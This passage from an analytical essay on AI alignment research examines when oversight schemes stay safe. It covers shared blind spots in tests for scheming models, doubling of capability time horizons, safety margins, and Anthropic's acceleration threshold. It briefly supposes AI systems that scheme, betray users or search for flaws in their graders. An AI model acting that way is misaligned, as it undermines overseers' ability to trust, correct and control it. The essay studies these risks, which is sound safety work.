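Chen and colleagues also warn that alignment research may fall behind improvements in capability, because feedback on capability is easier to get. Their agents could try hundreds of ideas because each took about half an hour on one chip, but more serious faults may appear only after an AI has worked on something for days. Some new faults will have no benchmark.

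### Errors that no reviewer catches

Bowkis and colleagues set aside sabotage and assume that the AI researchers are honest. They see the greatest danger instead in tasks that have no clear standard of success and on which human judgement is systematically wrong. For example, nobody can directly measure whether a powerful AI would betray its users if it got the chance. Researchers have to measure something else, such as its honesty in tests, and then judge how much that shows.

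AI systems that do research learn from human judgements, so they would also learn the errors in them. Training that rewards approval also leaves the mistakes that reviewers are least likely to notice. Some of those mistakes may look unlike human ones. For example, Bowkis and colleagues imagine an agent that tests a model for scheming and saves the test in a file with "scheming_test" in its name, where the model might see it.

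Results that are individually sound can still lead to a false conclusion when combined. Suppose each of three tests misses a scheming model 10% of the time. All three will miss it in 1 case out of 1,000 if their misses are independent, but may miss it in 1 case out of 10 if they share a blind spot. An assessment that assumed independence would then understate the risk a hundredfold, even though each test's error rate was accurate. Copies of one AI share their training, so they are likely to share blind spots.

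In most sciences, later work exposes errors like these. Here, a misaligned AI might already be in use by then.

Chen and colleagues chose faults with public benchmarks partly because of this argument, so their results cover the easier cases. The evidence on the harder cases is less encouraging. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and that its staff considered none of them useful. Designing good evaluations is one of the most important things AI would have to do under the hand-over plan. Carlsmith responds that automated experiments could improve the methods people use to judge research, and then help with the harder parts. This is plausible, but the 2026 results don't yet demonstrate it.

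### Ideas that fail but are worth repairing

Another objection to a strict bar is practical. One reader of Garrabrant's argument imagined someone throwing away a bright but flawed idea after realising that it doesn't scale, when more experienced people might have repaired it. The reader didn't accuse Garrabrant of demanding perfection, but wanted researchers to publish such ideas with their weaknesses marked, particularly if they are safer in some respects than current practice.

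Debate between AIs is a good example of an idea that was worth keeping. If researchers had given up on it because of obfuscated arguments, they would not have developed prover–estimator debate.

The test can be used to identify what a scheme depends on, and needn't work as a filter. Another reader, who designs question-answering systems, said that those designs are robust to scale as long as the box around them holds, and fail if it doesn't. Other researchers can use a result like that to decide where to work, and a company can use it to see what it would be relying on if it used the design.

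### How long would a margin last?

The case for requiring a scheme to work at every scale is that capabilities may pass the safe range before anyone notices. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) gives METR's estimate from November that the time horizons of leading models are doubling about every 3.6 months. The tasks are mostly software work, and the best public models have time horizons of about 27 hours.

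If a scheme is safe up to *m* times the current horizon, and the horizon keeps doubling every 3.6 months, the scheme will stay within its safe range for 3.6 × log₂ *m* months.

| Safety margin | At the current pace | If progress became twice as fast | If progress became half as fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tenfold | 12 months | 6 months | 24 months |
| Hundredfold | 24 months | 12 months | 48 months |

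Multiplying the margin by ten adds only a year. A tenfold margin over 27 hours is 270 hours, or nearly seven weeks of full-time work.

The doubling time is more certain than the horizons. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) repeated the analysis while allowing for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people. The doubling time always changed by less than 10%, so the 12 months would change by about one month at most. But a plausible systematic error in the human times would multiply or divide every horizon by 2.3. If the safe limit came from the same set of tasks, this error would cancel out. If it came from a separate argument about what an AI could do with a given amount of work, a tenfold margin might really be about fourfold and would be gone in less than eight months.

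In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) argues that such figures overstate what AI does in practice. He compared horizons extrapolated from benchmark scores with data on real work inside OpenAI and Google. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated horizons were 33 and 41 times longer than the companies' figures. OpenAI's figure also grew much more slowly between June and October than the extrapolations predicted. By this measure, a margin would last longer than the table suggests.

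That is only partly reassuring for alignment schemes. An AI that looks for a flaw in its grader gets a score for every attempt, much as it does on a benchmark, and models improve fastest at tasks they can check. Overseeing an AI often takes the kind of judgement that models are worse at. Benchmark horizons may therefore predict fairly well how quickly AIs learn to exploit a scheme, even if they are a poor guide to how quickly AIs learn to do useful research.

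The pace could also change. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) looked at how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's research. METR's central estimate, as reported in Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), is that capabilities are advancing about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range of roughly 1.3 to 3 times. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, takes this as strong evidence that AI will soon automate AI research, but only moderate evidence that progress would then keep accelerating until it reached superintelligence, because a shortage of computing power might still slow it down.

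### What a bounded criterion would have to specify

A bounded criterion may still be the best available. Christiano gives ARC's programme low odds of success, so developers will probably have to use schemes that nobody has shown to be safe in the limit. But "safe enough for now" is too vague to check. A usable criterion needs a capability range, a way to measure where a system falls in it, and a rule for stopping before the system exceeds it.

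The range should refer to whichever ability would break the scheme. For the reward button, that is the ability to find a way to seize the button and to predict that it would work. For a suggester and a verifier, it is the gap in ability between them. General measures of ability can miss both. Chen and colleagues tested a definite range, up to 4.7 times the original model's size, but size is only a loose guide to what a model can do.

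Measurement may be the hardest part. METR's estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol varied more than twentyfold depending on how it counted cheating, so a tenfold margin would not cover the difference. A measurement can also look reassuring until the failure occurs, as it did in the traffic simulation.

The stopping rule has to allow for delay. Suppose a developer measures its models every three months and needs another three to replace a scheme. At the current pace, horizons grow 3.2-fold in those six months. If the measured horizon might also be too low by a factor of 2.3, the developer has to stop while the supposed limit is still at least 7.3 times the measured horizon. If progress became twice as fast, that margin would have to be about 23-fold. The rule should also cover models the developer uses only internally, because they can cause harm before any release.

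A threshold in Anthropic's safety policy shows some of these difficulties. Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that the company meets it when capabilities progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research, and AI is plausibly the cause. METR's range of 1.3 to 3 includes values above and below two. In early November, Anthropic said it might "imminently meet" the threshold, while Cotra thought the evidence showed that it already had. A few days later, the company said in an amended securities filing that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models.

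The policy allows for that, because it applies if the company observes or expects the faster pace. This is sensible, since a rule that waited for an undisputed measurement could come into force too late. But outsiders have few ways to check such a rule. METR had unusually deep access to Anthropic, but the company redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster.
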